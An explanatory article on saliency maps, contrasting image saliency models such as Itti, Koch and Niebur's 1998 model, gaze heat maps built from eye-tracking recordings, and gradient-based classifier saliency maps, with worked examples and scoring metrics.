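# Saliency maps for image classifiers and how they differ from gaze heat maps

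## What "saliency map" and "heat map" mean

A saliency map is a picture whose brightness at each point shows the importance of the matching place in an original image. Vision scientists introduced the term in the 1980s as part of a theory of attention. Researchers who study eye movements later adopted it, as did engineers who want to know why a computer program labelled a photograph as it did. These groups define importance differently, so two saliency maps of the same photograph can look nothing alike and both be correct.

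In a photograph of a dog on a lawn beside a bright red ball, a program that compares every patch with its surroundings will mark the ball, because it is the only red thing in a mostly green scene. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998) built a program of this kind in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*. In a photograph containing an orange telephone box, their program identified the box as the most salient location.

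People would mostly look at the dog, especially its face. *Dog Experts' Brains Distinguish Socially Relevant Body Postures* reports eye recordings from volunteers who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. In the dog pictures labelled "toward", the eleven people in the control group spent about 1.1 seconds on the dogs' heads and a third of a second on their bodies. The split depended on pose. In the "away" pictures, the same people divided their time almost evenly between head and body, and the dog experts spent longer on the body.

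An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It may have learned to recognise dogs by their fur, but if most of the dog photographs in its training set showed lawns, it may have learned to rely on grass. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, deliberately produced this kind of failure by adding a small white square to the corner of every car picture used to train a cat-or-car classifier. The classifier then got 98% of test pictures right when the cars had the square and 63% when they did not. An otherwise identical classifier trained without the square scored 86.5% on the ordinary pictures. No human viewer would think of the square as part of a car, but a good saliency map of the first classifier should highlight it.

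### Four maps and one display format

An *image saliency map*, also called a bottom-up saliency map, marks places that stand out from their surroundings. It uses only image features, such as colour and contrast, so it needs no viewer or classifier. A *gaze heat map* is a smoothed map of where recorded viewers rested their eyes on an image. A *predicted gaze map* is a prediction of where people will look, made by a model trained on such recordings. A *classifier saliency map* gives each place in an image a number for its influence on, or contribution to, a classifier's score for one class.

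Image saliency maps and predicted gaze maps are easy to confuse because a program produces both from the photograph alone. They differ in whether the program follows a rule about image features or has learned from records of where people looked. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) uses both kinds. Its image saliency maps come from the 1998 model, which combines contrasts in colour, intensity and orientation, and from a second model built on similar features. Its predicted gaze maps come from DeepGaze, a neural network that draws on human fixation data. A model trained on gaze can learn that people look at faces, while a rule about contrast includes nothing about faces. Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues (2026), in *AVAtt*, compared both kinds of map with the recorded gaze of people viewing 283 paintings. The 1998 model's maps had an average correlation of 0.49 with the viewers' gaze, and maps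 from the best gaze-trained models reached about 0.70.

Unlike the other kinds of map, a classifier saliency map is specific to a class as well as an image. A classifier with a thousand classes yields a thousand maps of the dog photograph, including one for "dog", one for "tennis ball", and one for each class that doesn't appear in the picture. The phrase "the saliency map of a photograph" is therefore ambiguous even when the classifier is specified, but it usually means the map for the class with the highest score.

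Salient object detection, a related task, outlines the main object in a picture. In a photo of a dog, it would fill in the whole dog evenly.

The term "heat map" refers to a way of displaying numbers as colour or brightness, here over an image. The numbers can measure anything, such as temperature on a weather map. In eye tracking, the usual form is a semi-transparent layer over the original picture, as *Disrupted visual input unveils the computational details of artificial neural networks* describes it. Classifier maps very often take the same form. *Machine Learning Techniques for Simulating Human Psychophysical Testing* puts both under a single heading, "Saliency Maps for ML Models and Humans". Its human maps show how long viewers looked at parts of a face, with warmer colours for longer times. Its machine maps come from Grad-CAM, a method that works from a classifier's internal activity.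 A red patch over an eye therefore represents a share of viewing time in the human maps but a quantity computed from the network in the machine maps, and readers can't tell which from the colour alone.

### How the word travelled

The phrase "saliency map" goes back to Koch and Ullman (1984), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Selecting one Among the Many*, they asked how the visual system decides which part of a scene to examine next. They proposed that early vision keeps separate maps for simple properties such as colour, orientation and direction of movement. A further map, which they "termed the saliency map", would combine these into "one global measure of conspicuity". By conspicuity they meant how much a location differs from its neighbourhood. A red blob is conspicuous among green blobs but much less so among other red ones. A network of simple units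 would then find the most active point on the map, and attention would move there. In this theory, the saliency map was a sheet of nerve cells, or of something that works like them, rather than a picture for people to look at.

Later work usually cites the journal version, Koch and Ullman (1985), *Shifts in selective visual attention*. Itti and Koch (2001), in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, credit it with the first explicit and neurally plausible architecture for controlling visual attention. By then the 1998 model had turned the proposal into a program that took ordinary digital photographs. It was still a model of bottom-up attention, the kind that the scene itself triggers. Itti and Koch's example is a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos, which catches the eye whatever the viewer is doing. Top-down attention depends on the viewer's task, so someone trying to identify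 the breed of the dog on the lawn has good reason to ignore the ball.

The 1998 paper did not equate its map with human gaze, and cautioned that one of its results did not necessarily show any similarity between the model's path and human fixations. *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) observes that bottom-up models gradually shifted from finding conspicuous regions to predicting eye movements. In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) found "saliency map" used for any "map that predicts fixations", whether or not it involved contrast. The standard public contest for such models is still called the *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark*. Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues score its entries against recordings hidden from the entrants, including the gaze of 39 people who looked freely at 300 scenes for three seconds each.

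The use of the term for classifiers has a different origin. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a classifier's score for a class. They computed this influence from the score's gradient and called the result a "class saliency map". Their definition does not involve contrast with the surroundings or human gaze, and none of their thirteen references is a study of visual attention. They expected the influential pixels to coincide with the object, but this is a guess about how trained classifiers behave, and it would be wrong for a classifier that relied on the background, such as a lawn.

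All of these senses are still in use. General reference works define a saliency map, in one sentence, as showing either where people's eyes go first or what matters most to a machine learning model. *Relating Blindsight and AI* (2022) defines it only as "a representation of how human eyes shift their fixations across an image". Kerkouri and colleagues use "saliency map" for smoothed recordings of real viewers, so their maps are gaze heat maps. The "saliency maps" in *Psilocybin-induced modulation of visual salience processing*, a study of eye movements, are predicted gaze maps from a later version of DeepGaze.

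Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that, even when the term is limited to classifiers, the field has no consensus on what saliency maps are for. They point out that a map highlighting fur texture may help explain why a classifier chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but be irrelevant to why it chose "dog" over "cat".

### Pixels, scores and gradients

A digital image is a grid of pixels, which are stored as numbers. A greyscale pixel has one number, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and the grid of all the red values is one colour channel. A colour photograph of 640 by 480 pixels therefore has 307,200 pixels and 921,600 numbers. A map normally has one brightness for each pixel, so anyone who computes a value for each of the 921,600 numbers must also choose a rule for merging each pixel's three values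 into one.

A classifier takes in these numbers and computes a class score, also called a logit, for each class. A score can be any number, positive or negative. To turn scores into probabilities, most classifiers apply a function called softmax, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all. Suppose the scores are 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for car. The probability of "dog" is then 0.88. If a change to the picture lowers only the cat score, to 1, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.98, although the evidence for a dog is the same. Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for preferring scores when they generated typical images of a class. For the same reason, a map of the "dog" probability can highlight places that only lower the cat score.

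The gradient of a class score is a list of slopes, one for each number in the image. Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if that number changed slightly and all the others stayed the same. If raising a pixel's red value by 1 raises the dog score from 5.000 to 5.002, the slope there is about 0.002. A slope is negative if raising the number lowers the score. The size of the slope is the pixel's sensitivity. It holds for small changes to this particular photograph, so it may not predict the effect of a large change, such as painting the pixel black.

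A convolutional network, which is a type of classifier, computes many feature maps between the pixels and the scores. A feature map is a grid of activations in which each cell responds to a pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, in one part of the image. The grids usually get coarser from one stage to the next, so a cell in a late feature map covers a large block of pixels. Itti, Koch and Niebur also used the term "feature map" for the 42 contrast maps in their model, but they chose those features by hand, whereas a network learns its features during training.

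### Fixations, the fovea and visual angle

Only the fovea, a small central part of the retina, has receptors packed densely enough to see fine detail, so people keep moving their eyes to point it at whatever they want to see. Between movements, the eyes pause on roughly one place, and these pauses are called fixations. In Kerkouri and colleagues' recordings, the median fixation lasted 338 milliseconds, about a third of a second.

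Eye-tracking researchers measure distances in degrees of visual angle, which describe how large something appears to the viewer. They use degrees rather than pixels because a hundred pixels take up more of the visual field on a larger screen or at a shorter distance. At distance *d*, one degree covers a width of 2 × *d* × tan(0.5°). Kerkouri and colleagues' viewers sat 56.8 centimetres from the screen on average, so one degree was about a centimetre, or 36 pixels on their display. The viewers' eyes typically jumped four to five degrees at a time.

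### The "looking at" metaphor

Birchfield's textbook explains that, in a classifier saliency map, a pixel with a large gradient is one where a small change would most change the prediction. This is accurate enough, but the same sentence also describes it as a pixel the network is "looking at". *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) similarly says that the network "pays attention to" pixels with large gradients.

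The phrase is handy, but it suggests a process that does not take place. A person who fixates the dog's face sees the ball less sharply during that third of a second, and may never look at it directly. An ordinary convolutional classifier has no fovea and makes no fixations, and it receives the ball, the face and the grass at once and at the same resolution. It processes the pixels that are dark in its saliency map just as it does the bright ones. They are dark because changing them slightly in the image would hardly change the score. A dark region in a gaze heat map, by contrast, is one that the recorded viewers seldom or never fixated.

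Itti and Koch distinguish overt attention, which involves eye movements, from covert attention, which people can shift while their eyes stay still. A gaze heat map records only eye movements, so it measures viewers' attention indirectly. The word "attention" therefore fits a gaze heat map loosely, and it fits a classifier's gradient even less well because a classifier has no eyes.

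## Gaze heat maps: from eye recordings to a picture

An eye tracker produces a table of times and screen positions. Turning that table into a gaze heat map takes several steps, and most require the researcher to choose a rule or a number. Some of these choices determine which object in the picture is brightest on the map.

### From the camera to gaze samples

Most research trackers combine a video camera with an infrared lamp. Software finds the centre of the pupil and the lamp's reflections on the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and works out the direction of gaze from their relative positions. Because eyes differ in shape and size, each viewer first calibrates the tracker by looking at a series of dots in known places. The software then fits a formula that converts the camera's measurements into screen positions. In *Introduction to Eye Tracking* (2024), Kasneci, Maquiling and colleagues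 give nine dots as the widely adopted standard. The viewer then looks at a few extra dots in new places to test whether the formula also works between the original ones.

Some error always remains in eye tracking. *BubbleView* (2017), which introduced a substitute for eye tracking, reports that professional trackers are usually off by less than one degree of visual angle. *Fixation-pattern similarity analysis reveals adaptive changes in face-viewing strategies following aversive learning* reports an average error of 0.36 degrees with a laboratory tracker and a headrest. That would be 13 pixels on the screen Kerkouri and colleagues used to show paintings. An error of this size would rarely move a recorded glance from a dog to the ball beside it, but it could move one from a small dog's eye to its nose.

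The tracker then outputs gaze samples, each with a time, a horizontal position and a vertical position. Kasneci and colleagues print part of a recording with 120 samples per second. The horizontal position stays close to 2,600 pixels, then drops to 611 within 75 milliseconds and settles around 650. The steady stretches are fixations, and the drop is a saccade, the fast jump of the eyes between fixations.

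Researchers also discard some recordings. In *Category differences in similarity between fixation density maps and psychological potential fields*, Awano and Hayashi (2026) recorded 25 students looking at sketches and excluded seven who had too many gaze points off the screen or too few valid fixations in the first three seconds.

### Grouping samples into fixations

Software usually finds fixations by the speed or spread of gaze samples. A velocity rule computes how fast the gaze moved between neighbouring samples. It assigns samples below a threshold, often 30 to 50 degrees per second, to a fixation and faster ones to a saccade. Each unbroken run of slow samples becomes one fixation, placed at the run's average position. A dispersion rule adds the horizontal and vertical ranges of the gaze positions in a short window of samples. If the total is under a limit, the window grows one sample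 at a time until the total passes the limit, and the samples up to that point form one fixation.

Neither rule has a natural threshold. If the velocity limit is too high, slow saccades count as fixations, and if it is too low, small tremors break one fixation into several. *Detecting gaze shifts of moving observers in dynamic environments* warns that a value tuned to one person or recording set-up may not suit another. In *Disentangling bottom-up vs. top-down and low-level vs. high-level influences*, Schütt, Rothkegel and colleagues (2018) set the limit for each trial according to how much gaze speed varied. They also discarded fixations shorter than 50 milliseconds, which were probably the tail ends of saccades. *Systematic classification differences across eye movement detection algorithms* compares seven threshold-based methods, including one with an extra limit for eyes following a moving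 object.

These settings change how a heat map looks. In *Informative or Misleading?*, Bojko (2009) drew heat maps from one set of recordings of 13 people looking at a page for 12 seconds. Raising the minimum length of a fixation from 80 to 200 milliseconds made the whole map cooler because it removed the short fixations. Plotting the raw samples without grouping them into fixations enlarged the red area, because samples from saccades and tremors then counted too.

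### Pooling viewers and weighting fixations

Most gaze heat maps combine several viewers' fixations, so the researcher must decide how much each fixation adds to the map. Bojko distinguishes four kinds of map, and each can make different viewing behaviour look the same.

| Kind of map | What a viewer adds at a place | Behaviour that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation count | One unit per fixation | Ten fixations by one viewer, or one each by ten viewers |
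| Absolute duration | The length of each fixation | One fixation of 900 ms, or nine of 100 ms |
| Relative duration | The share of that viewer's own viewing time | 2 seconds out of 6, or 20 seconds out of 60 |
| Viewer percentage | One unit if the viewer looked there at all | A single glance, or repeated long looks |

People who look at a picture for longer have more influence on its count and absolute duration maps. Awano and Hayashi could safely use absolute duration because everyone saw each sketch for the same time. In *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System*, Ralekar, Choudhary and colleagues (2021) asked people to identify ornate letters and left each letter on the screen until they answered. Because viewing times could vary, the researchers divided each fixation's length by the time that person took to answer.

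Duration is also hard to interpret. Kasneci and colleagues note that longer fixations typically go with difficulty in processing, so a bright patch in a duration map of a web page may mark a confusing label rather than an interesting one. Pooling also hides differences between people. If a map of the dog photograph is equally bright on the dog and the ball, it could mean that everyone looked at both, or that half the viewers looked only at the dog and half only at the ball.

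### Smoothing with a Gaussian

At this stage the data are still a scatter of points. To make a continuous map, the software replaces each point with a Gaussian, a smooth round hill that is highest at the fixation, and adds the hills together. Statisticians call this kernel density estimation, and the hill is the kernel. With *N* fixations at positions *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, where *n* = *N*, the density at any place *x* is

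*p*(*x*) = (1/*N*) × Σⱼ (1 / 2π*h*²) × exp(−|*x* − *x*ⱼ|² / 2*h*²)

Here |*x* − *x*ⱼ| is the distance from *x* to fixation *j*, and *h* is the kernel's standard deviation, which sets how far the hill spreads. The hill falls to 61% of its full height at distance *h* from its centre and to 14% at 2*h*. For a duration map, the fixation's share of the total fixation time replaces 1/*N*.

The volume under each hill is one and the weights add up to one, so the finished map totals one. This normalisation makes brightness relative. If a second group of viewers spends just as long on the ball but much longer on the dog, the ball will be dimmer in their map. Display software often rescales the colours again so that the brightest point of every map is red.

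An example shows how the weighting and the kernel interact. Suppose three fixations lie on a horizontal line at 2, 2.5 and 8 degrees from the left edge of a picture and last 200, 200 and 600 milliseconds. With a one-degree kernel, the two on the left merge into one hill that peaks at 2.25 degrees. In the count map, this peak is 1.94 times as high as the one at 8 degrees. In the duration map, the two left-hand fixations have a weight of 0.2 each and the right-hand one has 0.6, so the left peak is only 65% as high as the right one. If a report shows only one of the maps, the place that appears "most viewed" depends on which map it shows.

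The kernel's width also changes the map. With a kernel of 0.2 degrees, the left-hand hill splits in two, and in the count map each half is only about 5% higher than the hill on the right. With a kernel of 3 degrees, all three fixations merge into one hill that peaks at about 2.9 degrees, where there was no fixation.

### Why one degree?

The usual width is one degree of visual angle. *How Free-Viewing Eye Movements Can Be Used to Detect the Presence*, a study of glaucoma patients, gives the two standard reasons. Its eye tracker could be off by up to half a degree, so the true gaze position lay somewhere in a small area around the recorded one. One degree is also roughly the size of the fovea, so a person who looks directly at a dog's eye sees the fur around it sharply too.

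Researchers don't all define the width the same way, however. The glaucoma study used a standard deviation of one degree. In the face-viewing experiment, "1°" is the full width of the hill at half its height, or a standard deviation of 0.42 degrees. Ralekar and colleagues state one degree, but their formula divides by *h*² instead of the usual 2*h*², so their effective standard deviation is 0.71 degrees. Kasneci and colleagues give a worked example with a standard deviation of two degrees, or 75 pixels on their screen. In two dimensions, a hill's height falls with the square of its width, so an isolated fixation would peak about 22 times higher with the narrowest of these kernels than with the widest.

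Both reasons for blurring by one degree concern a single eye and a single instrument, so they justify the blur only for a record of where particular people looked. A researcher who wants to know where people in general look also has to account for differences between viewers, because another 15 viewers would have produced different fixations.

### An estimate as well as a record

Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, treat the recorded fixations as a sample from an unknown distribution and the heat map as an estimate of it. The estimate is good if it predicts people who had no part in making it. To test this, they build the map from all viewers but one, check how much density it gives to the places where the remaining viewer looked, and repeat this for every viewer. The score is

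(1/*n*) × Σᵢ log₂( *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *p*_flat )

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the left-out viewer's fixations and *p*_flat is the density of a map that is equally bright everywhere. The unit is bits per fixation. One bit means that the map's density at the fixated places is, on average, twice that of the flat map, and two bits mean four times.

A map must be scored on a viewer whose fixations were left out of it. If the map includes everyone's fixations, each one adds a peak at its own location, so shrinking the kernel always seems to improve the score, even when the map becomes useless for predicting where a new viewer will look. When Agrawal and colleagues scored such maps on the same fixations used to build them, the scores were 0.30 to 0.35 bits too high.

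Schütt and colleagues had already used the leave-one-out test to choose kernel widths. The best standard deviations were 0.5 to 0.7 degrees for people memorising photographs (0.5 was the narrowest they tried) and 0.7 to 1.1 degrees for people searching for a hidden target. The right width depends on the number of fixations and how tightly they cluster, so no single width suits every picture.

Agrawal and colleagues give each fixation its own kernel width. They first make an ordinary map, then set the width for fixation *j* to α/√*p̃*(*x*ⱼ), where *p̃* is the density in that first map and α is a constant they fit to the data. Where the first map is four times as dense, the kernel is half as wide. A tight cluster of fixations on a dog's face therefore stays sharp, while a stray glance at the grass spreads into a broad, faint patch.

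They then mix this map with three others: a flat map, a map of where people look in other pictures, and the prediction of DeepGaze MSDB, a recent gaze-trained network. They compute the proportions separately for each image. They used four sets of recordings to compare the result with the method the MIT/Tübingen benchmark had used until then.

| Recordings | Images | Viewers | Median gain per image (bits) | Largest gain (bits) |
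|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT1003 | 1,003 | 15 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| CAT2000 | 2,000 | 18 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| COCO-Freeview | 603 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| DAEMONS | 200 | 200 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

A gain of 0.26 bits means about 20% more density at the places where the left-out viewer looked, and 0.73 bits means about 66% more. The gains were smallest with 200 viewers per image, but the adaptive kernel still helped. The benchmark's old method tuned its kernel width to the data. The plain one-degree kernel, which was not tuned, did so badly that Agrawal and colleagues cut off its results in most panels of their chart, and they recommend abandoning it.

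These scores also set the ceiling for models that predict gaze, because a model should not be able to predict a new viewer's gaze much better than other people's gaze does. But on the benchmark's hidden COCO-Freeview images, DeepGaze MSDB scored 1.07 bits above a simple baseline, which was higher than the old human ceiling of 0.87. The new estimate of the ceiling is 1.14 bits. On two other hidden sets, MIT300 and CAT2000, the new ceilings are 1.45 and 0.59 bits, and the model scores 1.26 and 0.52. Agrawal and colleagues see substantial room for improvement, though by these figures the model already reaches 87% to 94% of the ceiling. The change was larger for video, where each viewer contributes only about 30 milliseconds of gaze per frame. The ceiling rose from 2.00 to 3.05 bits, and a leading model that had seemed almost perfect scored 1.91.

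Including DeepGaze MSDB in the ceiling used to judge it raises a concern about circularity. Agrawal and colleagues reply that the network contributes what it learned from other images and never sees the fixations under test. Also removing the left-out viewer from the network's training data changed the score by only 0.014 bits, which addresses the concern about leakage. But the fitting procedure can give DeepGaze all the weight, so the new ceiling could hardly have come out below the model's score, and only the size of the gap is informative. The procedure did this for some images, and their "human" maps are therefore predicted gaze maps. The adaptive kernel doesn't have this problem, and it brought substantial gains on its own.

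### Centre bias

One ingredient of that mixture, the map of where people look in other pictures, represents centre bias, which is viewers' tendency to look near the middle of a picture whatever it shows. Part of this bias may come from photographers tending to put their subject in the middle. Schütt and colleagues chose photographs whose main structure lay at the top, bottom, left, right or centre, along with some texture-like scenes, and still found the bias. It was strongest at the first fixation after the picture appeared. A prediction based on centre bias alone did well at that fixation, but its score fell to about 0.25 bits within a few fixations and stayed at that level.

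Experimenters often have viewers look at a small cross before each picture, and the cross's position can add to the effect. Ralekar and colleagues put theirs at the far left for this reason. Schütt and colleagues varied the position and, in their search experiment, also kept the cross on the screen for the first 125 milliseconds of each picture to delay viewers' first eye movement.

A bright centre is therefore weak evidence that something there attracted attention. In Agrawal and colleagues' fits, the centre-bias map received up to 93% of the weight, and the weight was highest for landscapes and a search display in which gaze followed no clear structure. Heat maps of two such landscapes would look much the same.

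### The viewer's task

People also look at different things depending on what they want to know. The classic demonstration comes from Alfred Yarbus, a Soviet psychologist whose book on eye movements appeared in English in 1967. He repeatedly showed a viewer a painting by Ilya Repin, in which a man walks in on a surprised family, and asked a different question each time. The viewer looked mostly at faces when judging the people's ages, but also looked at the clothes and furniture when asked about the family's wealth. In *Vision toolkit part 3. Scanpaths and derived representations for gaze behavior characterization* (2026), Laborde, Roques and colleagues credit this work with showing that where people fixate, and in what order, depends on their state of mind as well as on the picture.

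Yarbus's famous recordings come from a single person. Schütt and colleagues used data from 105 people who memorised 90 photographs, and from ten people who each spent eight sessions searching 25 photographs for small striped or blob-like targets. They conclude that the viewers' goal largely determined where they looked in the search experiment, and that goals can override the tendency to look at objects and other meaningful content. Because the two groups saw different photographs, this comparison is less direct than that of Yarbus, who kept the painting the same and changed only the question.

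A gaze heat map is hard to interpret without a stated task, because where people look depends on their goals. Bojko gives the example of a website, where people trying to log in will produce a very different map from people looking for a product. "Free viewing", where the viewer has no instructions, doesn't remove the problem, because people set goals of their own.

### What brightness leaves out

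A gaze heat map sums over fixations, so it doesn't preserve their order. Looking at the ball and then the dog produces the same map as looking at the dog and then the ball. Researchers who need the order draw a scanpath, with a dot for each fixation and lines joining consecutive dots.

The order of fixations matters even when only a map is needed, because gaze spreads out as viewing goes on. Schütt and colleagues gave viewers ten seconds per picture and found that the first fixation follows a distinct pattern, the next several gradually cover more of the scene, and the pattern becomes stable after about ten fixations. Viewers of the MIT300 images had three seconds per image, enough for at most about ten fixations, so the MIT300 maps mostly record the early phase.

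Gaze heat maps also miss covert attention, which is attention to places the eyes are not fixating. Eye-tracking studies commonly assume that people attend to whatever they fixate, and Ralekar and colleagues state this explicitly. The assumption works as a rule of thumb, but people also take in a great deal from the edge of their vision. For example, they can tell that a dog is standing on grass without fixating the grass. *BubbleView* cites an estimate that the fovea supplies half of the visual information that reaches the brain. The other half comes from places that may be dark on the heat map.

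A fixation does not show that the viewer used what they looked at. Ralekar and colleagues found that people who misread an ornate letter G had looked at a decorative extension of it, and they suggest that gaze heat maps partly explain how people recognise letters. The decoration may have misled these viewers, or they may have stared at it because it was the strangest part of a letter they had already failed to recognise. The map would look the same in both cases. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to remove the decoration and see whether the answers change.

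### Mouse and webcam substitutes

Laboratory eye tracking is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to collect similar maps over the internet. In *BubbleView*, people click on a blurred picture to reveal small round areas in full detail, and the clicks take the place of fixations. Another method keeps the picture sharp at the mouse cursor and blurs it more with distance from the cursor, so that moving the mouse imitates moving the fovea. *Why We Look Where We Look* adopts this blurring method to give a computer model a fovea.

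A mouse needs no calibration, and its position is exact. But viewers have to decide where to click, and they move their hands more slowly than their eyes. A click map probably misses the quick first glance that produces much of the centre bias, and it favours places that people think are worth inspecting. It is closer to a map of what viewers consider important, and the full title of *BubbleView* uses the term "image importance maps" for its results.

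A webcam records the eyes themselves, and Awano and Hayashi note that it has made large online experiments possible. However, webcam tracking is less accurate. *Webcam-based Eye Gaze Tracking under Natural Head Movement* (2018) separates the error of the device, which measures the eye from ordinary video, from the error of the calibration. Even if both were negligible, some uncertainty would remain, because a person can see something sharply without pointing the exact centre of the fovea at it.

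If a poor calibration shifts every sample in the same direction, the bright spot lands on the wrong object but still looks crisp. Random errors blur the map. Suppose a webcam scatters fixations around their true positions with a standard deviation of three degrees. Smoothing with a one-degree kernel gives a total blur of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 degrees, and narrowing the kernel cannot bring it below three. On Kerkouri and colleagues' screen, three degrees would be 108 pixels, enough to merge a dog's head with a ball beside it.

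## Image saliency maps: computing what stands out

The 1998 model by Itti and colleagues is the standard example of a program that computes an image saliency map, and researchers still compare newer methods with it. The photograph of a dog and a red ball on a lawn can show how it works.

### From pixels to 42 contrast maps

The program first makes progressively smaller copies of the photograph. It blurs the image slightly, then halves its width and height, and does this eight times, giving nine scales with the original as scale 0. A 640 by 480 pixel photograph shrinks to 160 by 120 at scale 2, 40 by 30 at scale 4, and about 3 by 2 at scale 8. One cell at scale 4 summarises a block of 16 by 16 original pixels.

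At each scale the program measures intensity, colour and orientation. Intensity is the average of a pixel's red, green and blue values. For colour, the program divides those values by the intensity to separate hue from brightness, then uses the results, *r*, *g* and *b*, to compute how red, green, blue and yellow the pixel is. Redness, for example, is *r* − (*g* + *b*)/2, with negative results set to zero. Very dark pixels get zero for every colour, because people can hardly see hue in the dark. For orientation, the program applies filters that respond to edges and stripes at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees.

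Suppose the ball's pixels have the values 200, 20 and 20 for red, green and blue, and the lawn's have 40, 160 and 40. Both have an intensity of 80, so the ball would blend into the lawn in a black-and-white photograph. After the division by intensity, the ball has a redness of 2.25 and a greenness of 0, and the lawn has a redness of 0 and a greenness of 1.5.

The program then compares each small area with the larger area around it, a step called a centre-surround difference. It subtracts the value at each place in a coarse copy (the surround) from the value at the same place in a fine copy (the centre). The centre comes from scale 2, 3 or 4, and the surround from a copy three or four scales coarser, which gives six pairs of scales and makes the surround 8 or 16 times as wide as the centre. The design imitates nerve cells in the retina and visual cortex that respond to light in a small region,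 but less strongly when there is also light around it.

For intensity, the model takes the absolute difference between centre and surround, which is zero on an even surface and positive for both a bright spot on a dark ground and a dark spot on a bright one. For colour, it compares red with green and blue with yellow. In the nerve cells it imitates, red in the centre excites the cell and green inhibits it, and the reverse is true in the surround. The response is therefore redness minus greenness in the centre, plus greenness minus redness in the surround. This gives 2.25 + 1.5 = 3.75 for the ball on the lawn, and −1.5 + 1.5 = 0 for a patch of lawn surrounded by lawn. The equation printed in the 1998 paper subtracts the surround's term instead of adding it, which would give 0.75 for the ball and 3 for the plain lawn. This contradicts the paper's description, so it is probably a sign error.

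The program uses six pairs of scales, so it produces 6 contrast maps for intensity, 12 for the two colour pairs and 24 for the four orientations, for a total of 42.

### The normalisation operator

Simply adding up the 42 maps would work badly. The ball appears strongly in only a few of them, while the blades of grass produce hundreds of small peaks in the orientation maps, and these could drown it out. Itti and colleagues therefore put each map through a normalisation operator that strengthens maps with one outstanding peak and weakens maps with many similar ones. It has three steps:

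1. Rescale the map so that its values run from 0 to a fixed maximum, *M*.
2. Find all the other local peaks and compute their average height, *m̄*.
3. Multiply the whole map by (*M* − *m̄*)².

Suppose the highest peak, *M*, is 10 in both the red-green map and an orientation map of the grass. If the other peaks in the red-green map average 2, the program multiplies that map by (10 − 2)², or 64, and the ball's peak rises to 640. If the other peaks in the orientation map average 9, the multiplier is (10 − 9)², or 1, and the highest peak stays at 10.

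The operator measures how unusual the strongest place is, rather than how strong its contrast is. If the lawn held two identical red balls and the map had no other peaks, *m̄* would be 10, so the multiplier would be zero and both balls would vanish from the map. In a real photograph, small peaks elsewhere would lower the average and prevent this.

### Three conspicuity maps and a moving focus

The program next shrinks the normalised maps to scale 4 and adds them up within each kind of feature. This produces three conspicuity maps, one each for intensity, colour and orientation. For orientation, it first builds and normalises a separate map for each of the four angles. It then applies the operator, written N, to all three conspicuity maps and averages them:

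*S* = ⅓ × [N(intensity) + N(colour) + N(orientation)]

Itti and colleagues kept the three maps separate until this point because they assumed that similar features compete with each other, while different kinds of features contribute independently. Most people mean *S* when they refer to the model's saliency map. For a 640 by 480 photograph, *S* has only 40 by 30 cells, so the smooth blobs in published examples come from enlarging it.

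The full model also simulates shifts of attention. Each cell of *S* charges an artificial neuron, and in a winner-take-all step, the neuron with the strongest input reaches its firing threshold first. The focus of attention, a disc with a radius of one-sixth of the picture's shorter side, moves to that neuron's location. The model then suppresses that area for 500 to 900 milliseconds of simulated time so that the next most salient place can win. Psychologists have observed this effect, called inhibition of return, in people. Because the focus moves every 30 to 70 milliseconds, it visits several other places before it can return to the first.

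An image saliency map is computed from the photograph alone, using fixed settings and no information about a viewer or a class label. A photograph therefore has the same map whether someone is looking for a dog or a ball, and whether a classifier labels it "dog" or "tennis ball". This makes the map a useful control. If a classifier saliency map looks much like the image saliency map, the classifier map may show little more than where the picture has contrast.

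The 1998 paper tested the model on displays that psychologists use to study pop-out, the effect in which an item that differs from all the others in one simple feature immediately catches the eye. When the target had a unique colour, intensity, orientation or size, the model always selected it first, however many other items there were. When the target differed only in a combination of features, such as a red horizontal bar among red vertical and green horizontal ones, the search time grew in proportion to the number of items. People show both patterns. For photographs, the paper reports that the model mostly selected faces, flags, people, buildings and vehicles, but notes that there was no objective reference for judging the results. Later researchers used recorded gaze as the reference.

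### Scoring a map against gaze

Four scores are common, and *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) describes how each behaves.

- **AUC**, short for area under the curve, is the probability that the map is brighter at a place where someone fixated than at a place chosen at random. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- **Centre-corrected AUC**, usually called shuffled AUC, takes the comparison places from fixations on other pictures. Those places are mostly near the middle, so a map that marks only the middle scores about 0.5.
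- **Normalised scanpath saliency**, or NSS, is the average of (*S*(*x*) − *μ*)/*σ* over all fixated places *x*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the map. A score of 1 means that fixated places are, on average, one standard deviation brighter than the map as a whole.
- **Correlation** compares the map with a gaze heat map *G* pixel by pixel. It is the covariance of *S* and *G* divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1.

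These scores penalise different mistakes. AUC depends only on the order of the brightness values, and mostly on the brightest areas, so a faint haze over places that nobody looked at has little effect on AUC. The same haze lowers the NSS. Correlation also depends on how much the researcher blurred the gaze heat map.

Bylinskii and colleagues scored simple reference maps on the 300 images of the MIT benchmark. The last column gives an estimate of how well a map from an unlimited number of viewers would score.

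| Score | Map of the centre only | Map from one other viewer | Map from unlimited viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Centre-corrected AUC | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| NSS | 0.92 | 1.65 | 3.29 |
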